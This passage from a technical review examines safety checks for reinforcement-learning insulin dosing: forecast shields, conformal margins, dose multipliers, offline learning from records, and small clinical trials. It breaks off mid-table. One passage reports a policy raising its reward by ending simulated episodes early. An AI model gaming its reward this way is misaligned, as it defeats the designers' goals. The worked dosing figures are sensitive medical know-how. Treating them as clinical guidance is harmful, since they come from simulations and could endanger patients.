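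Suspending insulin delivery also has a limited effect. Suppose a pump delivers 1 unit of basal insulin an hour and glucose is falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute from 110 mg/dL. A rule that waits for glucose to reach 70 mg/dL stops the pump after 27 minutes. A rule that uses a half-hour forecast stops it immediately, but over those 27 minutes this withholds only 0.45 units, enough to lower glucose by 9 mg/dL.

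### A forecast for every candidate dose

In their 2026 benchmark, Kwon and colleagues tested a predictive shield that forecasts the effect of each dose separately. A neural network, trained on 15 simulated days for each age group, generates several possible glucose curves. The program then finds the weighted mix of these curves that best fits the patient's recent data.

At each decision, the shield takes the policy's most probable boluses, pairs each with every available amount of carbohydrate, and forecasts glucose over the next two hours. It penalises any candidate whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper limit set somewhat under 180 mg/dL. When glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, it also discourages all but the two lowest bolus settings. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it does not use the forecast, but penalises every bolus and recommends carbohydrate, for example 15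 g.

The case for the 80 mg/dL threshold is a short theorem. Assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds true glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If the shield permits only doses whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The proof takes two lines:

1. With probability at least 1 − α, true glucose ≥ forecast − ε throughout.
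2. For a permitted dose, forecast ≥ 70 + ε throughout, so true glucose ≥ 70 + ε − ε = 70.

The threshold of 80 corresponds to ε = 10. The same argument with a margin below 180 covers high glucose.

### Where the system departs from the theorem

The proof is correct, but it depends on the assumption about forecast error. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at roughly twice the network's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main forecasting test. On unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was 12.8 mg/dL for adults, 16.3 for adolescents and 30.0 for children. If these errors were normally distributed around zero, the forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 27% of the time for adults and 39% for children, even when only a single moment is considered. Reducing that to 5% would require a threshold of about 96 mg/dL for adults and 132 for children, and the threshold for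 children would block most useful insulin. Fitting the mix of curves to each patient reduced the error by only 1 to 10%, which is too little to solve the problem.

The assumption also has to hold among the doses that pass the check, which is harder than holding on average across all candidates. Suppose the forecast is far too high for 5 of 100 candidates, and the shield passes all 5 but correctly rejects 80 of the other 95. The forecast is then far too high for 5 of the 20 doses that pass, or 25%. Repeated decisions also add to the risk. With α = 0.05 and eight boluses a day, the simulator's maximum, the chance of at least one failure in a day could reach 34% if failures are independent.

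A blocked dose can still be delivered. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of its probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to doses of 0, 2 and 4 units, and only the 4-unit dose fails the check. A penalty of 5 multiplies 0.7 by 0.0067, which leaves that dose with a probability of 1.5% after rescaling. A penalty of 15 leaves less than one in a million. But if a bad policy had given the unsafe dose a probability of 99.99%, the smaller penalty would reduce it only to 98.5%.

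The penalty is also the same size for every violation. After a large meal, a small dose might lead to a forecast peak of 200 mg/dL and a large dose to a forecast low of 50 mg/dL. The shield penalises both equally, so it doesn't change which of the two the policy prefers.

Finally, the forecast check is off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues found that small amounts of noise in this range made the shield overreact, often by repeatedly recommending carbohydrate. The simulator rejects boluses when glucose is below 70, but between 70 and 80 a small bolus can be delivered without a forecast check. At 75 mg/dL with a CF of 20, half a unit is enough to lower glucose to 65.

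### Results on unfamiliar patients

Kwon and colleagues added the shield to the policies that had lost time in range on unfamiliar virtual patients, without retraining them. In type 1 diabetes, time in range rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points, but that average appears to exclude CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that did not benefit. The average gain across all eight algorithms is about 4.5 points. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, gains ranged from 2.0 points for PCPO to 14.2 for PPO-Lagrangian, and CPO reached 95% time in range.

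PCPO, which had never learned to control glucose, stayed at about 35% in type 1 diabetes with or without the shield. The shield can only choose among the doses a policy proposes, so it cannot provide a treatment plan the policy lacks.

In type 2 diabetes without a pump, time in range rose for every algorithm, but by less than one point for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. For those two and PPO-Lagrangian, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean) rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this happens because rescue carbohydrate causes sudden rises in glucose. That explanation fits the event rates, since all three algorithms had fewer lows and more highs. The largest gain in time in range in this group, 11.8 points for CRPO, has a reported spread of zero between runs, so it may come from a single run.

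The next table shows the results for the predictive shield and a simpler fixed-rule shield in type 1 diabetes. As before, the event rates are probably not shares of the day. The benchmark reports two slightly different sets of averages, so the gains in the table differ from its headline figures by up to about a point.

| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
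| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| PCPO | None | 34.6% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| PCPO | Fixed rules | 34.3% | 4.0% | 39.1% |
| PCPO | Predictive | 34.9% | 6.2% | 36.9% |

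Both shields reduced low events for all eight algorithms, and the fixed rules reduced them more for each. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the predictive shield is better because it also avoids the extra highs, and it is clearly better on time in range and average risk. But someone mainly concerned about hypoglycaemia could reasonably prefer the fixed rules. The claim that the predictive shield reduced both kinds of event for every algorithm is too strong, since high events rose slightly for four of the eight.

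In the main tests, the researchers assumed that patients followed every accepted recommendation. When patients followed only half, PPO-Lagrangian with the shield kept glucose in range 80.7% of the time, compared with 84.4% at full compliance. The shield still added about five percentage points to time in range at half compliance. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried four penalty sizes at each compliance level and reported the one that gave the most time in range.

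Forecasting every candidate dose made the simulations take 33 to 41 times as long. The slowdown is unlikely to matter on a server, because decisions are five minutes apart, but it might on a pump, whose processor is far less powerful.

### How fixed rules can make control worse

Kwon and colleagues modelled the fixed-rule shield on the low-glucose suspension in commercial pumps and the insulin-on-board limits in bolus calculators. It has three rules:

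- below 70 mg/dL, block every bolus and make the patient eat carbohydrate
- above 250 mg/dL with less than 2 units on board, force a correction bolus
- below 100 mg/dL and falling, block every bolus

Each rule is sensible alone, but together they can make glucose swing between low and high. Carbohydrate takes time to reach the blood, so glucose may still be below 70 at the next reading, which triggers the first rule again. The simulator's usual gap between meals does not apply when glucose is this low, so four such readings in a row could bring 60 g of carbohydrate with no insulin, enough to raise glucose by 120 mg/dL in the earlier example. If glucose then passes 250, the second rule triggers a bolus, which may cause the next low.

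The third rule can cause high glucose even when no low occurs. If glucose is 95 and drifting down shortly before lunch, the policy may correctly select an early lunch bolus. The rule blocks that dose, so the meal arrives before the insulin.

The rules also use the same numbers for everyone. Two units of insulin lower glucose by 40 mg/dL in an adult with a CF of 20, but by 200 mg/dL in a small child with a CF of 100. Better settings might have removed much of the problem, so the results are evidence against these rules, not fixed rules in general. For instance, a pump that only suspends insulin never forces a correction.

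### Conformal calibration

A designer can also set the safety margin from the forecaster's past errors instead of assuming one. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses conformal calibration to do this in a controller called TSODE.

The program can set its margin using 99 forecasts that played no part in training. It records how far each forecast was above the true value and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the order, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th error. If the 95th error is 18 mg/dL, the program subtracts 18 from each new forecast and compares the result with 70. A forecast low of 92 becomes 74 and passes, while one of 85 becomes 67 and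 fails. The method does not require normally distributed errors or an accurate forecaster, but a less accurate forecaster gets a wider margin.

The method requires the new error to be exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that their order carries no information. Switching patients can violate this assumption. If the calibration errors had a standard deviation of 11 mg/dL around zero, and the forecast runs 10 mg/dL too high for a new patient who is more sensitive to insulin, the error will exceed the margin about 23% of the time instead of 5%. An inaccurate meal announcement can also violate the assumption. If someone announces 60 g and eats 30 g, the forecast includes glucose from food that was not eaten. Kwon and colleagues note that such guarantees often do not hold when the underlying environment shifts.

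The 5% is also an average over situations. If 90% of forecasts are for quiet periods and miss 1% of the time, the other 10%, perhaps after exercise, can miss 41% of the time without breaking the guarantee. Consecutive readings are another problem because 99 forecasts made three minutes apart cover only five hours, so a single unusual afternoon could affect them all.

TSODE applies its margin to a weighted average and the overall slope of a 30-minute glucose forecast. If a proposed bolus fails, the program searches between zero and that dose for the largest one that passes. It bypasses the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, though limits on insulin on board and late-night dosing still apply. The 30-minute horizon is a serious weakness because most of a bolus's effect comes after the forecast ends.

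In simulated adults, TSODE kept glucose in range for 83.8% of the time on average and below 70 mg/dL for 8.8%, more than twice the clinical limit of 4%. The abstract's figure of 87.9% in range is the average of just three adults, and the paper gives the size of the whole group as ten in one place and six in another. A PID controller did much worse, with glucose below 70 for 21.8% of the time, but its average glucose was 98.5 mg/dL against a target of about 120, which suggests poor tuning.

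Liu and colleagues also trained TSODE on two adults and tested it on a third, where it achieved 88.9% of time in range and 3.8% below. They compare this with 75.1% in range for PID, but their table lists that figure for a different adult. For the adult they tested, PID achieved 89.3% in range and 10.0% below. TSODE therefore reduced time below range in the new patient but did not improve time in range. The paper does not report how often forecasts stayed within the calibrated margin, so the calibration remains untested.

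### Dose multipliers and forecast limiters

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, use no forecast. Their safety mechanism has two stages. During training, the reward falls as glucose moves away from 112.5 mg/dL, halves outside the range of 70 to 180, and is zero below 50. After the policy has chosen a dose, a separate module multiplies it by

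(glucose / 112.5) × (glucose / previous glucose)²

The multiplier is zero below 80 mg/dL, and the module also reduces insulin at night. If glucose has fallen from 95 to 90, the multiplier is 0.72 and a dose of 0.2 units becomes 0.14. If it has risen from 190 to 200, the multiplier is 1.97 and the same dose becomes 0.39.

A module that can double a dose does more than limit doses for safety. It also does not account for insulin on board, so it keeps enlarging doses while glucose is rising after a meal, even if enough insulin is already under the skin. Sensor noise has a large effect too. If true glucose is steady at 150, readings of 145 and then 155 would raise the multiplier by 14% through the squared term alone.

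The simulated results were nevertheless good. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy for each of simglucose's 30 virtual patients and tested it for ten days without meal announcements. Median time in range was 87.5%, median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.75%, and no patient fell below 50. PID control with meal information had medians of 76.5% and 2.9%. Without a run that omits the multiplier, we can't tell how much the dose check contributed to these results. Each policy also needed more than 4,000 simulated days (about 11 years) of training on its own patient.

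*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines a learned policy with model predictive control. A second network, trained on data the policy generates, forecasts glucose. At each decision, the program simulates 30 dose sequences over the next half hour and discards those predicted to be unsafe. It uses the first dose of the best remaining sequence, and the policy also learns from this dose. If the program discards every sequence, a limiter adjusts the policy's dose with Zhao and colleagues' multiplier.

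The paper defines an unsafe glucose forecast inconsistently, as below 54 mg/dL in one passage and as below 70 or above 250 mg/dL in another. Under the second definition, the limiter could take over because forecast glucose is too high. If glucose had risen from 230 to 240 mg/dL, the limiter would multiply the dose by 2.3.

These checks also begin only when the forecaster's typical error for the next five-minute reading drops below 15 mg/dL, so the earliest and riskiest learning happens without them. A network could meet this threshold without having learned what insulin does, because even when glucose is changing by 2 mg/dL a minute, a forecast of no change is wrong by only 10 mg/dL after five minutes.

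In ten virtual adults, the combined controller spent 72.5% of the time in range, compared with 70.0% for the learned policy alone and 69.9% for a standard basal-bolus regimen. It spent 1.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 0.9% for the standard regimen, which had the advantage of receiving meal information in advance. In ten virtual children, the standard regimen clearly outperformed the combined controller. The researchers attribute this partly to children's greater sensitivity to insulin and sharper glucose swings.

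| Design | Virtual patients | Basis of the check | Time in range | Time below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSODE (Liu and colleagues) | 6 or 10 adults | 30-minute forecast with calibrated margin | 83.8% (mean) | 8.8% |
| Two-stage mechanism (Zhao and colleagues) | 30, all ages | Current glucose and trend | 87.5% (median) | 0.75% |
| Hybrid limiter (*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm*) | 10 adults | 30-minute forecast, then glucose and trend | 72.5% | 1.5% |

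The designs were tested with different meals and patients, so the table can't be used to rank them. Of the studies here, only Kwon and colleagues ran the same trained policies with and without a check, so their benchmark is the best evidence of what a check adds.

### Insulin already given

No dose check can remove insulin that has already been delivered. Suppose someone with a glucose of 130 mg/dL and a CF of 20 has 4 units on board from lunch. They also have 30 g of carbohydrate still to absorb, which should raise their glucose by 60, so the forecast is 130 + 60 − 80 = 110. If a brisk walk then makes the insulin 50% stronger, the 4 units will lower glucose by 120 instead of 80, taking it to 70. If they also ate 15 g less carbohydrate than they announced, it will fall to 40.

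The lunch bolus may have passed every check because the forecast was reasonable when the pump delivered it. Suspending basal insulin now would have little effect in time. The person needs about 15 g of carbohydrate to raise their glucose by 30 mg/dL, so the shield of Kwon and colleagues recommends food as well as blocking boluses. In their main simulations, the patient always eats the recommended food. A pump that delivers only insulin has to sound an alarm instead, which helps at night only if someone wakes up.

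## Learning from patient records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records. Hospitals, pumps and CGMs already store years of doses and glucose readings, so nobody has to take an exploratory dose while the policy learns. But the program cannot test its estimates during training, so if it wrongly rates an untried dose as excellent, nothing corrects the mistake until someone uses the policy on a patient.

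### How an untried dose gets a high value

Suppose the records cover one person whose glucose is 190 mg/dL at bedtime and whose correction factor (CF) is 20. They took 2 units on 40% of such nights, 3 units on 50% and 4 units on 10%. The overnight return, the share of readings in range minus the share below, averaged 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76 for the three doses. A program that fits a straight line to these results gets

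value = 0.44 + 0.08 × dose

For 8 units, the line predicts a return of 1.08, above the maximum possible return of 1. That dose would actually lower glucose to about 30 mg/dL. The program still selects it because no recorded night contradicts the line.

A neural network is more flexible than a straight line, but it can overestimate or underestimate the value of untried doses, and choosing the dose with the highest estimate favours overestimates. If ten untried doses are all worth 0.50 and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest estimate will average about 0.81.

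The mistake also spreads to earlier decisions. A dose's value includes the highest value available in the next situation, so a dinner bolus that leads to 190 mg/dL at bedtime gets credit for a night worth 1.08 instead of 0.76. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such errors by trying the action and observing the result, which an offline program cannot do.

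### Conservative values and recorded doses

Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), fits the values by minimising

α × (average value of the policy's doses − average value of recorded doses) + ½ × average squared error on the records

The second term keeps values close to the recorded results. The first lowers the value of doses that the new policy gives more often than the records do, and α sets its strength. For a single decision with a separate value for each dose, the solution is

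conservative value = fitted value − α × (π/β − 1)

where π is the probability of the dose under the new policy and β is its share in the records. The table applies this to the bedtime example with α = 0.02.

| Dose (units) | Share in records | Share under new policy | Fitted value | Conservative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 10% | 60% | 0.76 | 0.660 |

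A dose of 8 units has no recorded results to offset the penalty, so the penalty keeps lowering that dose's value. In a neural network, the value stops falling only when lowering it further would change the values of recorded doses.

The new policy's true average return is 0.72, and the conservative estimate is 0.66. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the estimate is at or below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof covers policies that choose only among doses in the records. The bound applies to the average over the policy's doses, so estimates for individual doses can still be too high, as they are here for 2 and 3 units.

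Caution can also hide a real improvement. The best recorded dose was 4 units, but it now ranks below 3 units. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the basic form of the conservative penalty tends to underestimate values too much.

Another approach penalises distance from the recorded doses. In the example, the program could subtract 0.05 × (dose − recorded dose)² from the fitted value and average the result over the recorded nights. The best dose is then 3.5 units, 0.8 above the recorded average of 2.7. With either method, a "conservative" policy stays close to the recorded doses, which are not necessarily low. If the recorded doses were too large, the new policy's doses will probably be too large.

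### Offline learning on simulated records

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022) compared CQL with two other offline algorithms, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) and TD3-BC, on 30 virtual patients (adults, adolescents and children). BCQ trains a second network to generate doses like those in the records, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. TD3-BC modifies a standard learning algorithm, TD3, by penalizing departures from recorded doses. TD3 also limits overestimation by using the lower of two value estimates.

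The policy set only the basal rate, every three minutes, while an ordinary bolus calculator set the mealtime doses. It received four hours of glucose readings and estimates of active insulin and carbohydrate. The reward was a negative risk score, with an extra penalty of 100,000 if glucose left the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. The penalty prevented the policy from increasing its total reward by ending an episode early, a problem that the Seldonian Toolkit's developers also had to fix.

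The records were also simulated. To generate them, Emerson and colleagues tuned a PID controller for each virtual patient, added random variation to its basal doses and a 10% error to the carbohydrate estimates, and ran it for 208 days. They trained the offline policies on the resulting data and compared them with the tuned PID controller and an online algorithm, SAC-RNN, in ten-day tests.

| Algorithm | Time in range | Time below 70 | Tests that left 10–1,000 mg/dL |
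|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| SAC-RNN (online) | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC increased time in range by 3.7 percentage points, or about 53 minutes a day, without increasing lows. Children gained the most, with time in range rising from 54.2% to 60.1% and time below range falling from 1.7% to 0.3%. BCQ achieved a similar time in range but more than doubled time below range, and CQL had few lows but more high glucose. A researcher with only real records could not have run these tests to choose an algorithm.

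Some of the gain may come from carbohydrate data rather than better learning, since Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that the offline policies received these data and the PID controller did not. The PID controller's 61.6% is also well below the roughly 72% that several commercial systems achieve in everyday use, although the simulated meals and patients make a direct comparison unreliable.

TD3-BC performed worse when it learned from records of poorer treatment. When the records came from a PID controller with the 20th-best settings, TD3-BC spent 4.7 points less time below range than that controller. But its time below range was still 8.1 points higher than when it learned from the best controller's records, and about twice the clinical limit of 4%. TD3-BC needed about 100 days of data to match or beat PID on both measures. In another test, gaps in the CGM data reduced its time in range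 by 7.3 points, possibly because the researchers had filled each gap with the target glucose level, which the policy could not distinguish from a real reading.

Emerson and colleagues trained their algorithm on simulated records, although Robohub's *Machine-learning method used for self-driving cars could improve lives* (2023) describes it as learning from patient records and from "the decisions of the patient". They call the simulator FDA-approved, but the software they cite is simglucose. The basal doses in their records varied at random and not for hidden medical reasons, an advantage that real records seldom have. The study supports offline learning under those conditions, and the researchers name real retrospective data as the next step.

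### GLUCOSE and insulin after heart surgery

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) used real patient records in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. Their program, GLUCOSE, recommends an insulin dose of up to 10 units each hour during the first day after surgery. The stress of surgery often raises glucose even in people without diabetes, and only about 15% of the patients in the development data had diabetes.

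The dosing program GLUCOSE combines conservative Q-learning (CQL) with a method that learns the whole distribution of returns for each dose, so it can represent a small chance of a very bad result. The researchers trained it on 5,228 patients from one Boston hospital and tested it on 920 others from the same hospital. They then validated it externally on 649 patients from a database covering 208 US hospitals.

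The reward limits what that distribution can show about hypoglycaemia. An hour between 140 and 180 mg/dL earns 0.2, and any hour below 70 or at 220 and above earns −1, so a reading of 40 mg/dL earns the same as one of 220. A reading of 100, within the usual target range, earns −0.49, which is lower than the −0.40 for a reading of 200. The formula also subtracts a small amount for large insulin doses.

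| Return (95% interval) | Internal test | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE, estimated | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) | −0.63 (−0.74 to −0.52) |
| Treating clinicians | −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) | −1.02 (−1.16 to −0.89) |

The clinicians' returns come from their patients' actual outcomes, but GLUCOSE's are estimates from a value function fitted to the records, because no patient received its doses. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one with the best lower limit on the internal test patients, so part of the internal result is probably luck. The estimated advantage was 1.29 for those patients and 0.39 for the external patients, who were not used to choose the model. The intervals come from resampling patients and do not account for error caused by unrecorded reasons for a dose.

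The external group also included only 12% of the patients who otherwise qualified, because the researchers excluded 4,838 with unclear drug records. They ran GLUCOSE on most of the excluded patients and found similar recommendations, but without reliable insulin records they could not estimate the results of the recommended doses.

### What the experts' doses measure

Desman and colleagues also compared GLUCOSE's doses with reference doses for 20 patients, ten from each data set. Two endocrinologists wrote hourly doses for each patient, and the average of their doses was the reference. Both endocrinologists had the complete record, including later glucose readings and the doses the treating clinicians had given. Six other clinicians then wrote doses using the same information. GLUCOSE used only the information available at the time of each dose.

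| Source of doses | Average difference from reference, internal (units/hour) | External (units/hour) |
|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Treating clinicians | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Senior intensivists | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensivists | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 | 2.28 |

GLUCOSE was significantly closer to the reference than the treating clinicians were, but did not differ significantly from the other three groups. The tests probably overstate the certainty, because they appear to count each hourly dose separately even though the doses in each data set came from only ten patients. The external difference of 1.90 units is also large compared with the average dose in the Boston data, 2.2 units an hour.

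A policy can be dangerous even if its doses differ little from the reference on average. Suppose the endocrinologists' reference dose is 2 units every hour for 24 hours. A policy that always gives 1 unit differs by 1 unit on average. A policy that gives 2 units in 22 of the hours and 10 units in each of the other two differs by only 0.67 units, so it scores better despite giving 16 extra units in two hours. The reference is also untested, because no patient received the endocrinologists' doses and their effects are unknown.

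Two more intensivists, who did not know the source of each regimen, rated GLUCOSE's regimens at least as highly as those of senior intensivists for safety, effectiveness and acceptability. Such a review can catch absurd doses, but reviewers can only predict what the doses would do.

In another analysis, time in range was highest among patients whose clinicians had happened to give doses close to those GLUCOSE recommended. Desman and colleagues take this as a sign that following the program could improve glucose control. But the doses may simply have been closest in patients whose glucose was easy to control. A stable patient needs little insulin, so the program and the clinician will both recommend a small dose, and glucose will stay in range whichever dose is given.

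In an earlier study, *A Reinforcement Learning–Based Method for Management of Type 1 Diabetes*, Oroojeni Mohammad Javad, Agboola and colleagues (2019) trained a program on 87 patients' hospital records to recommend a range for the daily dose of glargine, a long-acting insulin. They tested it only by checking whether the physician's dose fell within the recommended range, which it did in 53 of 60 cases. The lowest range ran from 6 to just under 15 units, so doses that differed more than twofold could both match it. At least two of the matches were doses of 15 units, which that range excludes. By this measure, a program would score higher for copying a physician's poor dose than for improving on it.

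### Missing reasons and rare events

Records often omit what a clinician or patient knew when choosing a dose. In hospital, for example, a nurse may give more insulin because a feed is about to start. GLUCOSE had no dietary data, which Desman and colleagues consider a minor problem because patients eat little on the first day after surgery. They found the largest disagreements at a glucose of about 140 mg/dL, where clinicians in the internal group gave 5.9 units on average and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The clinicians may have been overdosing, or they may have used information that GLUCOSE lacked.

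At home, someone may enter 60 g of carbohydrate, take 6 units of insulin and then eat only half the meal. The record shows low blood glucose after a normal bolus for 60 g, so a program may learn to give too little for a real 60 g meal. An unlogged run causes the same error.

Illness can make insulin itself look harmful, because sicker patients often have higher glucose and receive larger doses. Suppose 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients have these results:

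| Patients | Dose | Number treated | Still above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 2 units | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Mildly ill | 6 units | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 2 units | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Severely ill | 6 units | 80 | 48 (60%) |

The larger dose works better in both groups. But overall, 50% of patients who received 6 units still have high glucose, compared with 32% of those who received 2. If the records omit severity, a program would learn to give everyone 2 units, which would leave 50% of all patients with high glucose instead of the 35% expected with 6. CQL does not prevent this, because both doses are common in the records and its penalty is unlikely to change which one ranks higher.

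Recording how sick each patient is helps. GLUCOSE uses over 70 variables, including ventilation, drugs that support blood pressure, and an organ failure score. These variables cover much of the difference in severity between patients, but no list can include everything a clinician sees at the bedside.

Severe lows are hard to learn from because they are rare. In the hospital data used to develop GLUCOSE, 7.6% of patients, or about 470 people, had at least one reading below 70 mg/dL. If one in ten of them fell below 54 mg/dL, that would leave about 47 patients spread across many combinations of illness and dose. Even a method that learns the full distribution of returns needs examples of the worst returns.

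### The OhioT1DM data set

OhioT1DM is the most frequently used public clinical data set in glucose prediction research, according to a review cited in *Data-driven blood glucose level prediction in type 1 diabetes*. *The OhioT1DM Dataset for Blood Glucose Level Prediction* (Marling and Bunescu, 2020) describes eight weeks of data from each of seven men and five women with type 1 diabetes, all of whom used insulin pumps. The data set contains about 166,000 CGM readings, along with basal and bolus doses, finger-stick tests, fitness-band data, and self-reported meals, exercise, sleep, work, stress and illness.

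The carbohydrate figures came from a phone app and the pump's bolus calculator, according to *LSTMs and Deep Residual Networks for Carbohydrate and Bolus Recommendations*, and both contain the person's own estimates. Marling and Bunescu note that a forecast may be poor because the person forgot to report a meal. The dataset has no body weights or symptoms of hypoglycaemia, and the researchers shifted the dates to protect privacy, so nobody can use it to study seasonal changes.

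Eight weeks of records from twelve people are enough to compare short-term forecasting methods or develop software that handles gaps and errors in real data, but not to establish that a dosing policy is safe. The records cover a total of 1.8 years of treatment, so if each person had one episode of severe low blood sugar a year, they would contain about two.

*Deep learning for blood glucose level prediction* also uses a larger set, the DCLP3 trial data, which covers 112 people for six months, about 30 times as much treatment. But an automated controller adjusted their insulin, so the records are probably of little use for importance sampling. Testing on several sets is also worthwhile, since *Glucose-ML* (2025) compared ten public sets and found that the same forecasting algorithm could perform very differently from one to another.

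### A deep Q-network and its reported gains

In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) used OhioT1DM to build a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each available dose. They report effective glucose regulation, with a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dL and 64.06% of time in range, but the details do not support conclusions about patients.

The network learned by trial and error for ten episodes in a simulated environment that started from OhioT1DM data, so this was not strictly offline learning. In the results, the "mean" of 80.06 is the glucose level in one simulated state, at noon, an hour after a meal and a dose. A true average that low would be alarming, because ordinary variation could easily take glucose below 70.

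Taku and colleagues mainly compared their deep Q-network with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which forecasts glucose but does not choose doses. The deep Q-network's forecasts had a root mean square error of 12.39 mg/dL, slightly lower than the LSTM's, but a higher average error (9.85 compared with 3.69). The time-in-range figures, 64.06% and 62.10%, are hard to interpret as treatment results because the LSTM gives no treatment. Taku and colleagues conclude that their network outperformed fixed dosing, but they report no comparison with it.

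Their confidence intervals do not help because they treat the two models as a sample of two. The interval for average absolute error runs from −32.37 to 45.91 mg/dL, although this error cannot be negative. The researchers acknowledge that two models give weak statistical support and that ten episodes were too few for full convergence. They plan to use at least 300 episodes.

When Taku and colleagues explained one of the network's forecasts, they found that the recorded bolus had raised predicted glucose by 2.90 units. They suggest a delay in insulin's effect. Confounding is another possible cause. People take boluses when they eat or when their glucose is already high, so the model may have learned to treat a bolus as a sign of rising glucose.

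### Checks that can count against a policy

Comparing a policy's doses with clinicians' doses mostly measures how well the policy imitates clinicians. Accurate forecasts show that a model can predict glucose under existing treatment. Researchers learn more from tests that a dangerous policy would probably fail.

| Check on real records | Result that counts against the policy | What a pass leaves open |
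|---|---|---|
| Count recorded cases similar to each recommendation | Many recommended doses have few or no similar cases | Unrecorded reasons for the recorded doses |
| Estimate lows separately from the reward, in patients kept out of training and model selection | The upper limit on lows exceeds the accepted limit | Confounding and very rare events |
| Use the same method to estimate the clinicians' own return | The estimate misses the return that their patients actually had | Whether the method works for different doses |
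| Raise insulin on board while keeping other inputs fixed | The recommended dose rises | Whether the dose is the right size |
| Ask clinicians to review the largest disagreements | They find good reasons for their dose that the policy lacked | Reasons that nobody remembers or wrote down |

The estimate of the clinicians' own return is especially useful because the true return is known. If a value function estimates it at −0.5 when the recorded return was −1.29, there is little reason to trust its estimate for a new policy.

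Desman and colleagues propose silent deployment as the next step for GLUCOSE, with the program running during normal care without affecting any dose. This could expose missing inputs and implausible recommendations. To learn what the doses do, researchers must give them to patients, as they did with RL-DITR, a system trained on hospital records. The next section covers that trial.

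## Trials in animals and people, and the evidence needed for clinical use

Researchers have tested only a few reinforcement-learning dosing systems in animals or people. The trials are small, and they differ most in who made the final decision on each dose.

### RL-DITR on a hospital ward

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues developed RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai, covering about 120,000 days of treatment. A patient model forecasts glucose at seven points over the next day, and a policy model chooses the doses. The researchers trained the policy against the patient model, much as others train on virtual patients, and used a second training term to keep its doses close to clinicians' doses.

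The reward for each reading uses the risk score r described earlier. It is −1 below 70 mg/dL, and otherwise

reward = 1 − r/7.75, with r capped at 15.5

The cap takes effect at about 219 mg/dL, so the policy's penalty for a reading of 30 is no larger than its penalty for a reading of 220. GLUCOSE's reward had the same flaw. The patient model's forecasts were also off by 38 mg/dL on average, which is the difference between 110, well within range, and 72, nearly low.

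Wang and colleagues then tested the system in stages. For 40 past patients, they compared its doses with those of a panel of three endocrinologists. RL-DITR's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. In 40 cases from another hospital, experts who did not know the source of each plan preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating physician's 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.

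Next, the researchers installed the program in the hospital's computer system, and endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside. In a second review, after using the program for some weeks, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, clearly more than in the first. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust. Trust helps adoption but is weak evidence of safety, because doctors can also get used to bad advice.

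The final stage was a trial in 16 inpatients. For five days, the program proposed insulin doses, and the physician in charge confirmed or rejected them twice a day. Patients ate standard meals, had no scheduled exercise and kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged. Each new reading informed the next proposal, but the published method has no step that retrains the policy on the trial patients.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
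|---|---|---|
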